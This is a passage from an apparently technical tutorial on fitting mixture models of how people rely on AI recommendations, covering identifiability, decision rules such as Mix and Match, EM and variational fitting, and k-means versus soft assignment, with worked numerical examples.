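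People of the same type may also differ among themselves, which raises the number of trials needed. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, studied the same mathematical problem with texts in place of people and a language model's repeated yes-or-no ratings in place of decisions. They proved that if the amount of variation within two types is unknown, four trials are not always enough, but five are enough for almost all parameter values. An ordinary binomial mixture, which ignores this variation, gave 95% intervals that missed the true false-acceptance rate in all 42 settings they tested. People's decisions may vary less within a type than those ratings did within a category, but anyone who fits a binomial mixture to reliance data should check for such variation.

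The trials need not be identical. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) proves that 2K − 1 different trials are enough if no two types behave the same way on any of them. A disagreement in which the AI is far more confident than the person fails this condition, because Ana and Carla would both switch. Experimenters should therefore include plenty of disagreements in which the AI is less confident than the person.

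Researchers need only one decision per person if they assume more about how each type responds. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) cites a result by Follmann and Lambert for types that, like Dana and Eli, follow S-shaped logistic curves. If the AI's confidence takes q different values across the experiment, researchers can identify up to √(q + 2) − 1 types, so seven values are enough for two. They can do this from the shape of the average curve, because two steep curves with well-separated midpoints average to a curve with a plateau in the middle, which a single logistic curve never has. But if individual responses are not logistic, a single type could produce the same plateau, and researchers could not tell the two cases apart with one decision per person.

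### Chat assistants without a single recommendation

All these methods need a recommendation that a person can accept or reject, and a chat assistant might not give one. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes how an assistant can elaborate on its advice, answer objections, compare alternatives and restate its position over several turns. One solution is to fix the assistant's position in advance. The study assigned the AI a ranking of the options in order to measure how far each participant's initial ranking was from the AI's.

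In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in what people did on the screen. They gave 77 participants a chatbot and three tasks: ranking items by their importance for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the fraction of planted errors that remained in their final work. For the ranking, the score was based on how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.

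A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to compress each window into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar windows into 154 clusters. They kept the 54 clusters whose over-reliance scores were consistent between the data used to form the clusters and data held back for testing. Over-reliance was significantly high or low in 18 of these.

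Liu and colleagues identified five patterns from the clusters. In the trip task, for instance, people showing the high-scoring pattern copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those showing the low-scoring pattern did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Careful reading of the task at the start never appeared in a high-scoring cluster. In another pattern, found only in high-scoring clusters, people paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it.

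These clusters are groups of moments, so their sizes don't estimate how many people belong to each type. Each window is also assigned the participant's score for the whole task, so a minute of careful checking counts as over-reliant if the person later missed the errors. The score counts only planted errors, so it cannot distinguish someone who accepts all the advice from someone who checks it but misses those errors. The survival task comes closest to providing the data needed to model a mixture of reliance strategies, because participants ranked items both with and without the chatbot, but each person made too few rankings to estimate their strategy.

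## Writing down how one type decides

A mixture model needs a formula for each type that gives the probability that its members accept the AI's recommendation in a given case. The choice of formula limits which types we can find. If it leaves out the AI's confidence, for example, we can't identify people like Carla, however much data we have.

### Valuing the options, then choosing

Lu and colleagues used loan decisions from an experiment that Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) reported in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* Each of 404 participants assessed 40 applicants with the AI's help. They earned 10 points for a correct prediction. For a wrong one, 190 participants lost 5 points and the other 214 lost 20. Participants got no feedback during the task. The researchers told them that the AI's confidence was calibrated, so that recommendations made with 80% confidence would be right about 80%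 of the time.

The design was concurrent, so the researchers had to estimate what people would have answered alone. They asked another 211 people to assess applicants without the AI and state their confidence, then trained a neural network to predict the average answer and confidence from the applicant's details. The network predicted the average yes-or-no answer correctly 78% of the time, and its estimate of average confidence was off by about 6 percentage points. This method assumes everyone would initially judge each applicant the same way. Someone who is more optimistic about borrowers than average will therefore seem to reject "default" recommendations for no reason.

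Wang and colleagues split each decision into two steps, valuing the options and choosing between them. Let c be the person's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is right. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β, the expected utilities are:

U(accept) = c − β(1 − c)

U(reject) = (1 − c) − βc

The experimenters set β through the points, at 0.5 for one group and 2 for the other. A common formula for the choice itself is the logit rule:

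P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ[U(accept) − U(reject)]))

The parameter δ is the person's sensitivity to the difference in utility. At δ = 0 they are equally likely to pick either option, and at very high values they nearly always pick the better one.

The researchers defined ten ways of valuing the options and six ways of choosing, and looked for the combination that best predicted the decisions of participants left out of the fitting. They fitted each of the two penalty groups separately. Rules that used only the AI's confidence predicted decisions less well than a logistic regression on the applicant's details and the AI's output. Adding the person's own judgement to the choosing step improved the predictions, and so did adding it to the valuing step when the choice followed the logit rule.

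One of the choosing rules included a fixed probability that people would repeat their last action (accept or reject) out of habit, whatever its value. The best estimate of that probability was always zero. If the group had contained many Anas and Bens, people's last actions would have predicted their next ones well, and a positive estimate would have improved the fit. The zero estimate is therefore some evidence that pure followers and pure ignorers were uncommon in this task.

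The best-fitting rule used the person's judgement in both steps. Write a for the AI's confidence in its recommendation and h for the probability that the person alone would give to the same answer. The rule turns both into odds, shrinks each towards even odds with a power s between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. It then distorts the result with another power, w, as in prospect theory. The odds that the person gives to the recommendation being right are:

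[ a/(1 − a) × h/(1 − h) ]^(s × w)

For Carla's first applicant, a is 0.85, and h is 0.35 because she was 65% confident in the opposite answer. The product of their odds is about 3.05. She ends up 75% confident in the AI's answer if s × w is 1, and 64% confident if it is 0.5. In the choosing step, the rule raises the odds of accepting if she agrees with the AI and lowers them if she disagrees, and the change is larger when she is more confident. Her own judgement therefore counts twice, and the AI has to be more confident than she is before she is likely to switch.

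This rule predicted decisions about as well as the logistic regression, with less variation between rounds of testing. Since the regression does not model how people think, the result shows that the two-step description is compatible with the data, but not that people go through these steps.

### Deciding by self-confidence alone

*Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, by Mahmood, Lu and Yin, uses a simpler rule. A person keeps their own answer if their confidence in it is above a threshold τ, and otherwise adopts the AI's. The threshold can be fixed, or it can vary between people and occasions. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, someone who is 65% confident will adopt the AI's answer 70% of the time.

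Ana fits this rule with a threshold of 100%, and Ben fits it with a threshold below 50%. Carla does not fit it, because the rule does not use the AI's confidence. She was 65% confident about both applicants but switched for one and stayed for the other. A threshold that varies at random could produce that pair of decisions only by chance.

The rule also depends on how sure people feel, which may have little to do with how often they are right. Mahmood and colleagues used this dependence on confidence to train an AI for image classification. They gave more weight to images on which they expected people working alone to disagree, treating disagreement as a sign of low confidence. In an experiment with 130 participants, people helped by this AI classified 75% of images correctly, compared with 68% for people helped by a standard one, even though the new AI was less accurate on those images (67%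 against 73%). The gain suggests that people rely on the AI more when they are unsure, but someone using Carla's strategy would do that too, so the experiment doesn't test the threshold rule in particular.

Lu and colleagues' mixture predicted decisions more accurately than a single threshold rule in all three of their tasks. But the mixture both uses a different rule and includes several types, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences improved the predictions.

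### The Mix and Match rule

In the Mix and Match model, each type decides in four steps.

The first is the type's own judgement, a logistic model of the case. For a loan, it multiplies each feature of the applicant by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Each type has its own weights. With seven features and a constant, a type has at least eight parameters for judging loans but only two, β and δ, for using advice. Two fitted types may therefore differ mainly in how they judge borrowers.

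The second step averages the two sources of confidence in the recommendation:

c = (a + h) / 2

For Carla's first applicant, c is (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 0.60. For the second, where the AI was 55% confident, c is 0.45. If the person and the AI disagree, c is above one half exactly when the AI is more confident than the person, so the rule is a noisy version of Carla's strategy.

The third step calculates the expected utilities of accepting and rejecting, with β as the penalty that the person perceives for a wrong decision. Unlike in the 2022 experiment, β is now something to estimate. The fourth is a logit choice with sensitivity δ. Lu and colleagues based these steps on the model by Wang and colleagues, and with that model's utilities the probability of accepting is:

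P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ(1 + β)(2c − 1)))

One of the types fitted to the loan task has β = 0.52 and δ = 4.73, so δ(1 + β) is about 7.19. Suppose someone of this type is 75% confident in "repay" and the AI is 55% confident in "default". Then c is 0.4, and they accept with probability 19%. For Carla's first applicant, c is 0.6 and the probability is 81%.

The formula gives odd results when the person and the AI agree. If both are 55% confident in "default", c is 0.55 and this type accepts only 67% of the time. The other 33% of the time, the person gives an answer that both they and the AI think is less likely. Tejeda and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people who agree with the AI keep their answer.

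The model can also misdescribe Ana and Ben. If Ana is 90% confident in "repay" and the AI is 55% confident in "default", c is about 0.33. She accepts the AI's answer anyway, but no positive values of β and δ can make acceptance more likely than rejection when c is below one half. The model can still reproduce her decisions if its weights make her own judgement agree with the AI's in nearly every case, but it would then describe her as reaching the same answers independently rather than relying on the AI. It can reproduce Ben's decisions if its weights make him almost certain of every answer, although he may just distrust computers.

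The model's estimates of people's own judgements therefore need checking. Lu and colleagues compared them with the answers of people who had done the loan and diabetes tasks without AI help. Their model predicted these answers about as well as a model trained directly on unaided decisions, and better when there were few unaided decisions to train on. This is encouraging, but the test used yes-or-no predictions blended across the types. The decision rule uses each type's own judgement, including its confidence, and the test could miss errors in these.

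### Whether the penalty and the sensitivity can be separated

The acceptance formula contains β and δ only in the product δ(1 + β). The reason is that a wrong decision costs β whether the person accepted bad advice or rejected good advice. Subtracting the two utilities gives:

U(accept) − U(reject) = (1 + β)(2c − 1)

Raising β widens the gap between the better option and the worse one, but never changes which is better. It therefore has the same effect on choices as raising δ. The loan type above could have β = 0.52 and δ = 4.73, or β = 0 and δ = 7.19, or β = 1 and δ = 3.59. All three pairs give the same probability of acceptance at every value of c, so we could not distinguish them however many decisions we observed.

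This is a case of a general fact about choice models: multiplying all the utilities by a constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged (SAS software manual, *The BCHOICE Procedure*). So the scale of utility has no meaning until something else fixes it.

The data do determine the product, because the AI's confidence is known and varies between cases. The product is larger when acceptance rises faster with the AI's confidence, other things being equal. Lu and colleagues also give β a Beta distribution, which restricts it to values between 0 and 1, so δ must lie between half the product and the whole of it. If one type's product is more than twice another's, its δ must be larger. The restriction also means that β cannot represent the penalty of 2 that just over half of Wang and colleagues' participants faced.

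Within those limits, the estimates depend on the priors (the distributions assumed before seeing the data) and on details of the fitting procedure. Suppose the prior for β is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which peaks at 0.5, and the prior for δ is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. If the data fix one type's product at 4, the most probable values are β = 0.56 and δ = 2.6. If they fix another type's product at 12, the most probable values are β = 0.76 and δ = 6.8. The second type seems more afraid of errors and more sensitive to utility, but the data show only that its curve is steeper.

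Lu and colleagues report a positive correlation between β and δ across the types in every task. They take it to mean that people who are more averse to errors weigh their options more carefully. With symmetrical penalties, priors could produce the same correlation even without this tendency.

A different utility function would change this. Suppose people blame themselves for accepting bad advice but not for rejecting good advice. Accepting is still worth c − β(1 − c), but rejecting is now worth 1 − c. The two are equal when:

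c = (1 + β) / (2 + β)

Now β changes the value of c at which people switch, from 0.5 when β is 0 to 0.67 when β is 1, while δ mainly controls how sharply they switch. With β = 0.52 and δ = 4.73, acceptance would be 8% at c = 0.4 and 49% at c = 0.6, compared with 19% and 81% under the symmetrical rule. Researchers could estimate both parameters from enough decisions, provided they knew c accurately. In another version, a correct decision has a utility of 1 − β and a wrong one has a utility of −β. The difference in utility between the two options is then 2c − 1, so β has no effect on choices.

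The symmetrical rule matches how Lu and colleagues describe their fitted curves. They report that the steeper curves rise fastest around c = 0.5 and that the flatter ones are higher below that point. Under the rule, every type's curve passes through 50% at c = 0.5, and flatter curves are higher than steeper ones below that point and lower above it.

The best-fitting rule from 2022 has the same problem elsewhere. It depends only on s × w, where w is the distortion power, so a group with w = 1.99 and s = 0.3 would behave exactly like one with w of about 0.6 and s = 1. Wang and colleagues estimated w at 1.99 in the low-penalty group and 0.63 in the high-penalty group, and concluded that the two groups distorted probabilities in opposite ways, but behaviour alone can't separate w from s. The estimates of w hardly changed between five rounds of fitting, but the rounds shared most of their data,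 and the same procedure could produce the same arbitrary split between s and w each time.

The adjustment in the choosing step also has two parameters, one for the odds of accepting and one for the odds of rejecting, but only their sum affects the choice. The data can therefore determine only three quantities from the rule's five parameters. The researchers' comparison of overall beliefs is safer because it uses the product s × w. It showed that, for most combinations of AI and human confidence, participants believed the AI's recommendation less strongly when errors had worse consequences.

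### Before giving a parameter a psychological name

The quickest check is to combine the formulas into one expression for the odds of accepting, as above. If two parameters appear only as a product or a sum, researchers can replace them with one parameter, or fix one and repeat the analysis with other values. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, researchers could not separate how fast people learned from how consistently they chose, so they fixed the learning rate at 0.06. They also refitted their models with six values between 0.01 and 0.20 to see whether their conclusions depended on the rate they fixed. For Mix and Match, it would be simplest to report δ(1 + β) as a single steepness.

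More complicated models may have problems that can't be seen in the algebra. The usual test is parameter recovery, which *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes in four steps: fit the model to real decisions, use the estimates to simulate new decisions, fit the model again and compare the two sets of estimates. But this version of the test can make a model look sound when the priors, rather than the data, determine the estimates. The original estimates already lie where the priors put them, so the second fit will produce similar ones.

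Researchers should simulate from values that the priors do not favour. With the invented priors above and a product of 7.19, the estimate of β would be about 0.65 whether the type was simulated with β = 0.2 or β = 0.9. The estimates of δ could still look good, because across types whose products differ widely, the product correlates with the true δ and so the estimated δ will too. Researchers therefore need to check β separately.

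Simulation can also show whether an experiment can distinguish one rule from another. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, researchers generated 120 datasets from each of their models and checked which model fitted each dataset best. They identified one model correctly in 104 cases and another in 101. The same test for the threshold and averaging rules would need cases in which people have similar confidence in their own answers but the AI's confidence varies. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise looking for patterns that distinguish the models in simple statistics before fitting anything. Researchers could take people who were about 65% sure of their first answer and compare how often they switch when the AI's confidence is high and when it is low, since a fixed threshold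 predicts no difference.

Even a parameter that researchers can estimate well may not measure what its name suggests. If β is a perceived penalty, it should rise when the penalty for errors increases. An experiment could include a block of trials with no penalty for errors, where β should be zero and the steepness should equal the sensitivity, δ. If δ stays the same when participants start to lose points for errors, the increase in steepness gives β. But people may pay more attention when they can lose points, which would raise δ. The experimenters would need to rule that out, perhaps by checking whether accuracy without the AI also improves.

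A flat curve is equally ambiguous. Lu and colleagues describe types with flatter curves as more trusting because they accept more recommendations when c is below one half. Under the symmetrical rule, the same types also accept fewer when c is above one half, so their choices are closer to 50/50 in both cases. People of these types may care little about the difference in utility. But the curve would also flatten if the model's estimates of their own judgement were wrong, or if people who switch at different points, like Dana and Eli, were grouped into one type.

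The averaging rule also gives the person's confidence and the AI's the same weight, so it has no parameter for distrusting the AI. Someone who discounts the AI's confidence may reject the same recommendations as someone who overrates their own judgement, and the model can represent either person only by making that person's own judgements more certain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) separated these explanations in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they doubted the AI.

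The distinction matters because the two problems may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that showing people the AI's accuracy on past cases could correct a wrong belief about how good it is, whereas people who lack the motivation to process the information may need better incentives or a display that makes them stop and think. A low acceptance rate could result from either problem, so researchers should measure how accurate people believe the AI and they themselves are before naming the parameter that seems to explain the rate.

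## Estimating the types and their shares

Once each type has a formula, we still have to estimate its parameters and its share. If we knew everyone's type, we could find each type's switch rate by counting, but we don't. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm can start with guessed switch rates and shares. It uses them to calculate how likely each person is to belong to each type, re-estimates the rates and shares from those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

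### Six people and two types

Suppose six people each face ten trials in which their initial answer differs from the AI's, and they switch to the AI's answer 9, 8, 8, 3, 2 and 1 times. We want to fit two types, each with a constant switch rate. We start by guessing a rate of 0.7 for the high-reliance type, a rate of 0.3 for the low-reliance type, and a share of one half for each.

The E-step (expectation) calculates each person's responsibilities from the current guess:

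responsibilityₖ = shareₖ × p(data | type k) / Σⱼ shareⱼ × p(data | type j)

The first person switched nine times and stayed once. The probability of that sequence is 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.0121, for the high type and 0.3⁹ × 0.7, or about 0.000014, for the low type. The shares are equal, so they cancel, and the high type's responsibility is 0.0121 / (0.0121 + 0.000014), or about 0.999.

The M-step (maximisation) then re-estimates the rates and shares, counting each person towards both types in proportion to that person's responsibilities. The high type gets 0.999 of the first person's trials and switches, 0.994 of the second's and so on. Its totals are 25.0 switches in 30.3 trials, a rate of 0.83. The low type gets the remaining 6.0 switches in 29.7 trials, a rate of 0.20. The high type's new share is the average of its six responsibilities, 0.504.

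With these new values, we repeat the E-step. The table gives the high type's responsibility for each person in the first two rounds.

| Switches out of ten | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.994 | above 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.994 | above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The type of the person with three switches was the least certain, but it becomes nearly certain in the second round because the two rates are now further apart. After that, the estimates barely change, settling at rates of 0.83 and 0.20, with about half the people in each type.

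### Why the likelihood never falls

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed decisions, and EM never lowers it. The reason is that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For one person's data and any set of weights rₖ that add up to one, this means:

log Σₖ shareₖ p(data | k) ≥ Σₖ rₖ log[ shareₖ p(data | k) / rₖ ]

The left side is the log-likelihood. The E-step sets the weights to the current responsibilities, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then chooses the rates and shares that make the right side, summed over people, as large as possible. The left side is never smaller than the right, so it rises at least as much. In the six-person example, the log-likelihood goes from −34.83 to −32.69 in the first round, and all later rounds together add less than 0.01.

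EM can stop at a poor solution even though it never lowers the log-likelihood. If we had started both types at a switch rate of 0.5, they would fit each person equally well. Every responsibility would then be one half, and the M-step would give both types the overall switch rate, 0.52. Further iterations would change nothing. The log-likelihood would stay at −41.56, the same as for a one-type model, and the observed decisions would be about 7,000 times less probable than under the good solution.

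Wu (1983) proved in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* that, under conditions that hold for many models, EM's estimates can settle only at stationary points, where the likelihood is locally flat. These include the highest peak, but also lower peaks and saddles. EM is guaranteed to find the highest peak only in special cases, such as when the likelihood is sufficiently smooth and has a single peak.

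The equal start above is a saddle point, and almost any difference between the starting rates is enough to leave it. When two rates are nearly equal, each round multiplies the gap between them by the ratio from the excess-spread test (the variance of the counts divided by the binomial variance). For these six people the ratio is about 4.2, so starting rates of 0.52 and 0.51 would separate almost fully in five rounds. If the ratio were below 1, the gap would shrink and the two types would merge.

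Lower peaks in the likelihood are harder for EM to escape. Suppose a population has three equally common types that switch on 10%, 30% and 90% of trials, and each person faces 100 trials. We start EM with one type at 20% and two near 90%. The type at 20% absorbs the 10% and 30% groups, and the other two split the 90% group. Someone who switched 30 times is over 10⁴⁰ times more likely under a rate of 20% than under one of 90%, so EM gives the two high types almost no responsibility for that person, and their estimated rates stay near 90%.

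Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, used the same arrangement to settle an open question about mixtures of bell curves. They proved that with three or more types, the likelihood can have bad peaks even when the groups are equally common and well separated and the data are unlimited. Recruiting more participants therefore does not protect against a bad starting point. The log-likelihood at a bad peak can fall short of the best by any amount.

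### Restarts, labels and near-empty types

Researchers usually run EM from many random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. One common method picks as many people at random as there are types and uses their data as the starting values. If the types are equally common, the chance of picking one person of each type is 50% with two types, 22% with three and 1.5% with six. These figures aren't success rates, because EM can recover from some starts that miss a type, but Jin and colleagues proved that the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the number of types. For the two or three types found in most reliance data, a few dozen restarts take little computing time and are usually enough, though they might not be enough for ten types.

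Starting rates shouldn't be exactly 0 or 1. A type that starts with a rate of 1 gives zero probability to anyone who ever stayed with their own answer, so only people who always switched can be assigned to it, and its rate stays at 1.

It helps to look at all the restarts, not just the one with the highest likelihood. If they end at different likelihoods, some are stuck on lower peaks. If they reach the same likelihood with clearly different rates and shares, the data can't determine those values and more restarts won't help. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) illustrates this with simulated data from two binomial types and only two trials per unit, where the likelihood has a long ridge of almost equally good solutions instead of separate peaks.

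Restarts can differ harmlessly in the order of the types they find. If we had started the first type at 0.3 and the second at 0.7, EM would have found the same two types in the opposite order. Three types can come out in six orders, and six types in 720. Zhang and Martinez had this ordering problem with their two categories of text and solved it by requiring the "positive" category to have the higher acceptance rate. We can likewise call whichever type switches more "high-reliance".

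The order of the types matters when someone combines results from several runs. Averaging the "first type" over two runs with opposite labels would give a rate of 0.52, which describes neither type. *Model-based Clustering* (2018) notes that sorting the types by one parameter is enough to fix the labels when each run produces a single best estimate. The data must determine that parameter, so for the Mix and Match model, sorting by the steepness δ(1 + β) would be safer than sorting by β. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, recommends asking only questions whose answers don't depend on the labels, such as what fraction of people belong to types with a switch rate above one half.

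A fitted type can also end up with almost nobody in it. If a type makes up 5% of the population, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 40 people contains none of its members. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) points out that the data then carry no information about that type's parameters. If we fit more types than the data contain, the surplus types either shrink towards a share of zero or become copies of other types. Green notes that both leave the fitted distribution unchanged. A third type with a share of zero could have any switch rate, so listing its rate beside the others in a table would be misleading.

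Types with one or two members cause a milder problem. If a type's only member switched ten times out of ten, its estimated rate is 1, and the model gives any refusal by a member of that type a probability of zero. A weak prior prevents this. For example, adding one imaginary switch and one imaginary refusal to each type would change the estimate to 11/12, or about 0.92.

### Classifying a newcomer

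To classify someone who wasn't in the original data, we keep the fitted rates and shares fixed and apply the E-step to that person's decisions. With the values after the first round (rates of 0.83 and 0.20, and a high-type share of 0.504), one switch on one trial gives a responsibility of about 0.81 for the high-reliance type, and three switches in three trials give about 0.99.

Each switch multiplies the odds that a person is the high-reliance type by 4.1, and each refusal divides them by 4.6. A newcomer who switches once and then refuses once is back near even odds, with a 0.48 probability of being the high-reliance type. Only 56% of high-reliance people would switch three times in a row. Assigning everyone to their more probable type would misclassify about 19% of people after one trial and 9% after three.

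These calculations treat the rates as known, although they come from six people, and assume that the newcomer belongs to one of the two types. Suppose somebody switches on exactly half of 100 disagreement trials. Neither type fits this person, but the low type gets a responsibility of 99.7%, because 50% fits a rate of 20% slightly better than a rate of 83% and the small difference builds up over 100 trials. A responsibility only compares the types with each other, so we also have to check whether the person's decisions are plausible under the most probable type. Here they are not, since a person with a rate of 20% would almost never switch 50 times in 100.

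### Fitting the Mix and Match model

In the six-person example, each type had one parameter and the M-step only required counting. In the Mix and Match model, each type has a perceived penalty β, a sensitivity δ and a weight for every feature of the case. Lu and colleagues also wanted a posterior distribution, not just a single best estimate. The posterior gives the probability of every possible set of parameter values given the data. Calculating it exactly would require adding up the fit of every possible combination of values, which is not feasible.

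They therefore used variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. *On Statistical Optimality of Variational Bayes* (2017) describes the choice of family as a compromise between flexibility and ease of calculation. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If q is the simple distribution, D the data and Θ the parameters, then:

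log P(D) = { E_q[log P(D | Θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

Because the left side doesn't depend on q, raising the part in braces lowers the last term, the distance from q to the true posterior, without our having to calculate it. The part in braces is higher when q favours parameter values that fit the decisions well, and lower when q is far from the prior.

For each type, Lu and colleagues chose these families:

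- a multivariate normal distribution for the weights behind the type's own judgement;
- a Beta distribution for β;
- a normal distribution restricted to positive values for δ.

The multivariate normal can represent correlations among the judgement weights. But the approximation gives β and δ separate distributions and so treats them as independent, even though a higher β requires a lower δ to keep δ(1 + β) the same.

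*Beyond prediction* (2015) shows that when the true posterior is a normal distribution and the approximation ignores its correlations, the approximation understates the uncertainty of every correlated parameter. For two parameters with correlation ρ, the estimated variance of each is 1 − ρ² times the true variance. If β and δ had a correlation of −0.9, their estimated standard deviations would be 44% of the true values, and any intervals around the fitted β and δ would be much too narrow.

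The model also needs type weights, which serve the same purpose as the responsibilities did for the six people, except that each trial has its own set instead of each person. Lu and colleagues describe a trial's weights with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of fractions that add up to one. It has one positive parameter for each of the K types, α₁ to α_K, and the expected weight of type k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α values. Before seeing the data, they set every α to 1/K.

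With two types, both parameters start at one half, so the expected weights are equal, but the prior favours lopsided splits and gives a 41% probability that one type has more than 90% of the weight. Suppose a decision is four times as probable under the first type as under the second. The E-step used earlier would then give the types responsibilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Adding these to the parameters gives 1.3 and 0.7, so the expected weight of the first type rises only to 0.65. Even if the second type could not have made the decision, the expected weight of the first would be only 0.75. A single yes-or-no decision contains little information about which type produced it.

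In the income task, however, Lu and colleagues report a weight of 0.87 for one of the two types across the whole data set. This exceeds the ceiling of 0.75, so the fitted weights must depend on more than this prior and one decision per trial. The procedure also optimises the Dirichlet parameters, which could explain the higher weight. That weight is legitimate if the optimisation pools information across trials, as EM does when it updates the shares. But if the optimisation fits each trial's parameters to that trial's own decision, it uses the same decision more than once and makes the weights too certain.

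The fitting alternates between two steps, as in EM. The E-step calculates each trial's type weights from the current parameters. The M-step changes the parameters to raise the expected log-likelihood under those weights. The M-step has no counting formula because the model contains logistic curves. *Nonparametric variational inference* (2012) names logistic regression as a standard case in which the usual closed-form updates are unavailable. Lu and colleagues instead use gradient steps, which are repeated small changes to the parameters in the direction that improves the fit fastest.

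Fitting by gradient steps can still go wrong from a bad starting point. Jin and colleagues proved their result on random starting points for a gradient version of EM too. Their theorem concerns bell curves, but a Mix and Match model with several types can get stuck in the same way, with one fitted type covering two real ones. Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments five times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the predictive scores, but estimating the types requires keeping the best of many restarts instead.

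### Matching a new trial to the types

Predicting a new decision requires type weights for a trial whose outcome is unknown. Lu and colleagues assume that people tend to decide similar cases in similar ways, so they estimate the weights from those of similar trials in the training data. They measure similarity by Euclidean distance (straight-line distance across all the features) and give nearer trials more influence.

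Suppose there are two types and three training trials. The first trial is nearly identical to the new one, so it has an influence of 1, and the others have influences of 0.5 and 0.1. The three trials' parameters for the two types are (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). The influence-weighted sums are (1.27, 0.33), and the prior adds 0.5 to each, which makes (1.77, 0.83). The first type's expected weight is therefore 1.77/2.60, or 68%. If the first type would accept the recommendation with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4, the model predicts acceptance with probability 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.4, or about 74%.

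Lu and colleagues draw several sets of weights from the resulting Dirichlet distribution and average them. This average approximates the expected weights, so using those directly would avoid the sampling noise.

The features need comparable scales before matching because distance depends on their units. If annual income is in dollars and the interest rate is in percentage points, a $1,000 difference in income will count for far more than a ten-point difference in interest, and the matches will depend almost entirely on income.

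A more serious limitation is that the matching formula uses information about the case but none about the person, although Lu and colleagues describe this stage as working out which types are responsible for a new individual's decision. If Ana and Ben face the same new applicant and the same recommendation, the model gives them the same type weights and the same prediction, even if Ana has accepted the last twenty recommendations and Ben has rejected them all. The newcomer calculation above, by contrast, uses only the person's own decisions.

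### Soft and hard assignment

EM is a soft method because each person can count partly towards several types. A hard method assigns each person only to the best-fitting type, re-estimates each type from its members, and repeats. The best-known hard method is k-means, which assigns each data point to the nearest of K centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

For the six people above, the two methods give the same result. A hard method would put the people with 9, 8 and 8 switches in one group and the rest in the other, and would estimate rates of 0.83 and 0.20 after one round. The methods give different results when types overlap, which happens when their switch rates are close or when each person has few trials.

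*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1997) compared EM and k-means on 10,000 simulated points from two overlapping bell curves, centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviations of 1.5. Both methods started at the true values. EM left these values almost unchanged. K-means, in a version that also estimates each group's spread, moved the centres out to −2.13 and 2.13 and reduced the standard deviations to about 1.3. This happens because k-means assigns each curve's overlapping tail to the other group, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

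When set to find two groups in a single bell curve centred at zero, k-means cut the curve roughly in half, with centres at −0.77 and 0.82. EM would tend to fit two identical types, which amounts to a single type. A version of k-means that accounts for the groups' sizes also did better, putting almost every point in one group.

The same thing happens with reliance data. Suppose a large group of people each toss a coin to decide whether to switch on each of five disagreement trials. K-means would divide them into those who switched at least three times and those who switched at most twice, with average switch rates of 69% and 31%. Now suppose there are two equally common types, with switch rates of 70% and 30%. K-means would report 75% and 25%. An analyst could easily mistake the coin-tossers' result for evidence of two types. With enough people, EM would recover the true rates in both cases.

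Hard assignment can also distort the estimated shares. If 20% of people have the 70% switch rate and 80% have the 30% rate, k-means would put 30% of people in the high-reliance group, because more low-reliance people than high-reliance people would be misclassified by chance.

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), participants chose whether to turn to an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance across 30 scenarios, and k-means divided them into three profiles. In the profile that favoured AI most, 32.8% of choices went to the AI, compared with 28.3% overall. If each participant made 30 choices and all had the same 28.3% chance of choosing the AI, individual percentages would vary with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. K-means could therefore produce a gap of this size by grouping people who chose the AI more often by chance, so the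 three profiles are weak evidence that participants differed in their trust.

K-means is useful for finding starting values for EM, and it is adequate when nearly all responsibilities are close to 0 or 1. Kearns and colleagues stress that neither method is wrong, because k-means is designed to divide the data well and EM to model the whole population well. A designer who has to give each user one of two interfaces must eventually divide the users, but soft assignment gives better estimates of the types' sizes and switch rates, which are properties of the population. The designer can fit the model with soft assignment first and divide the users afterwards, leaving those with responsibilities near one half on the default interface.

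## Choosing the number of types and testing them

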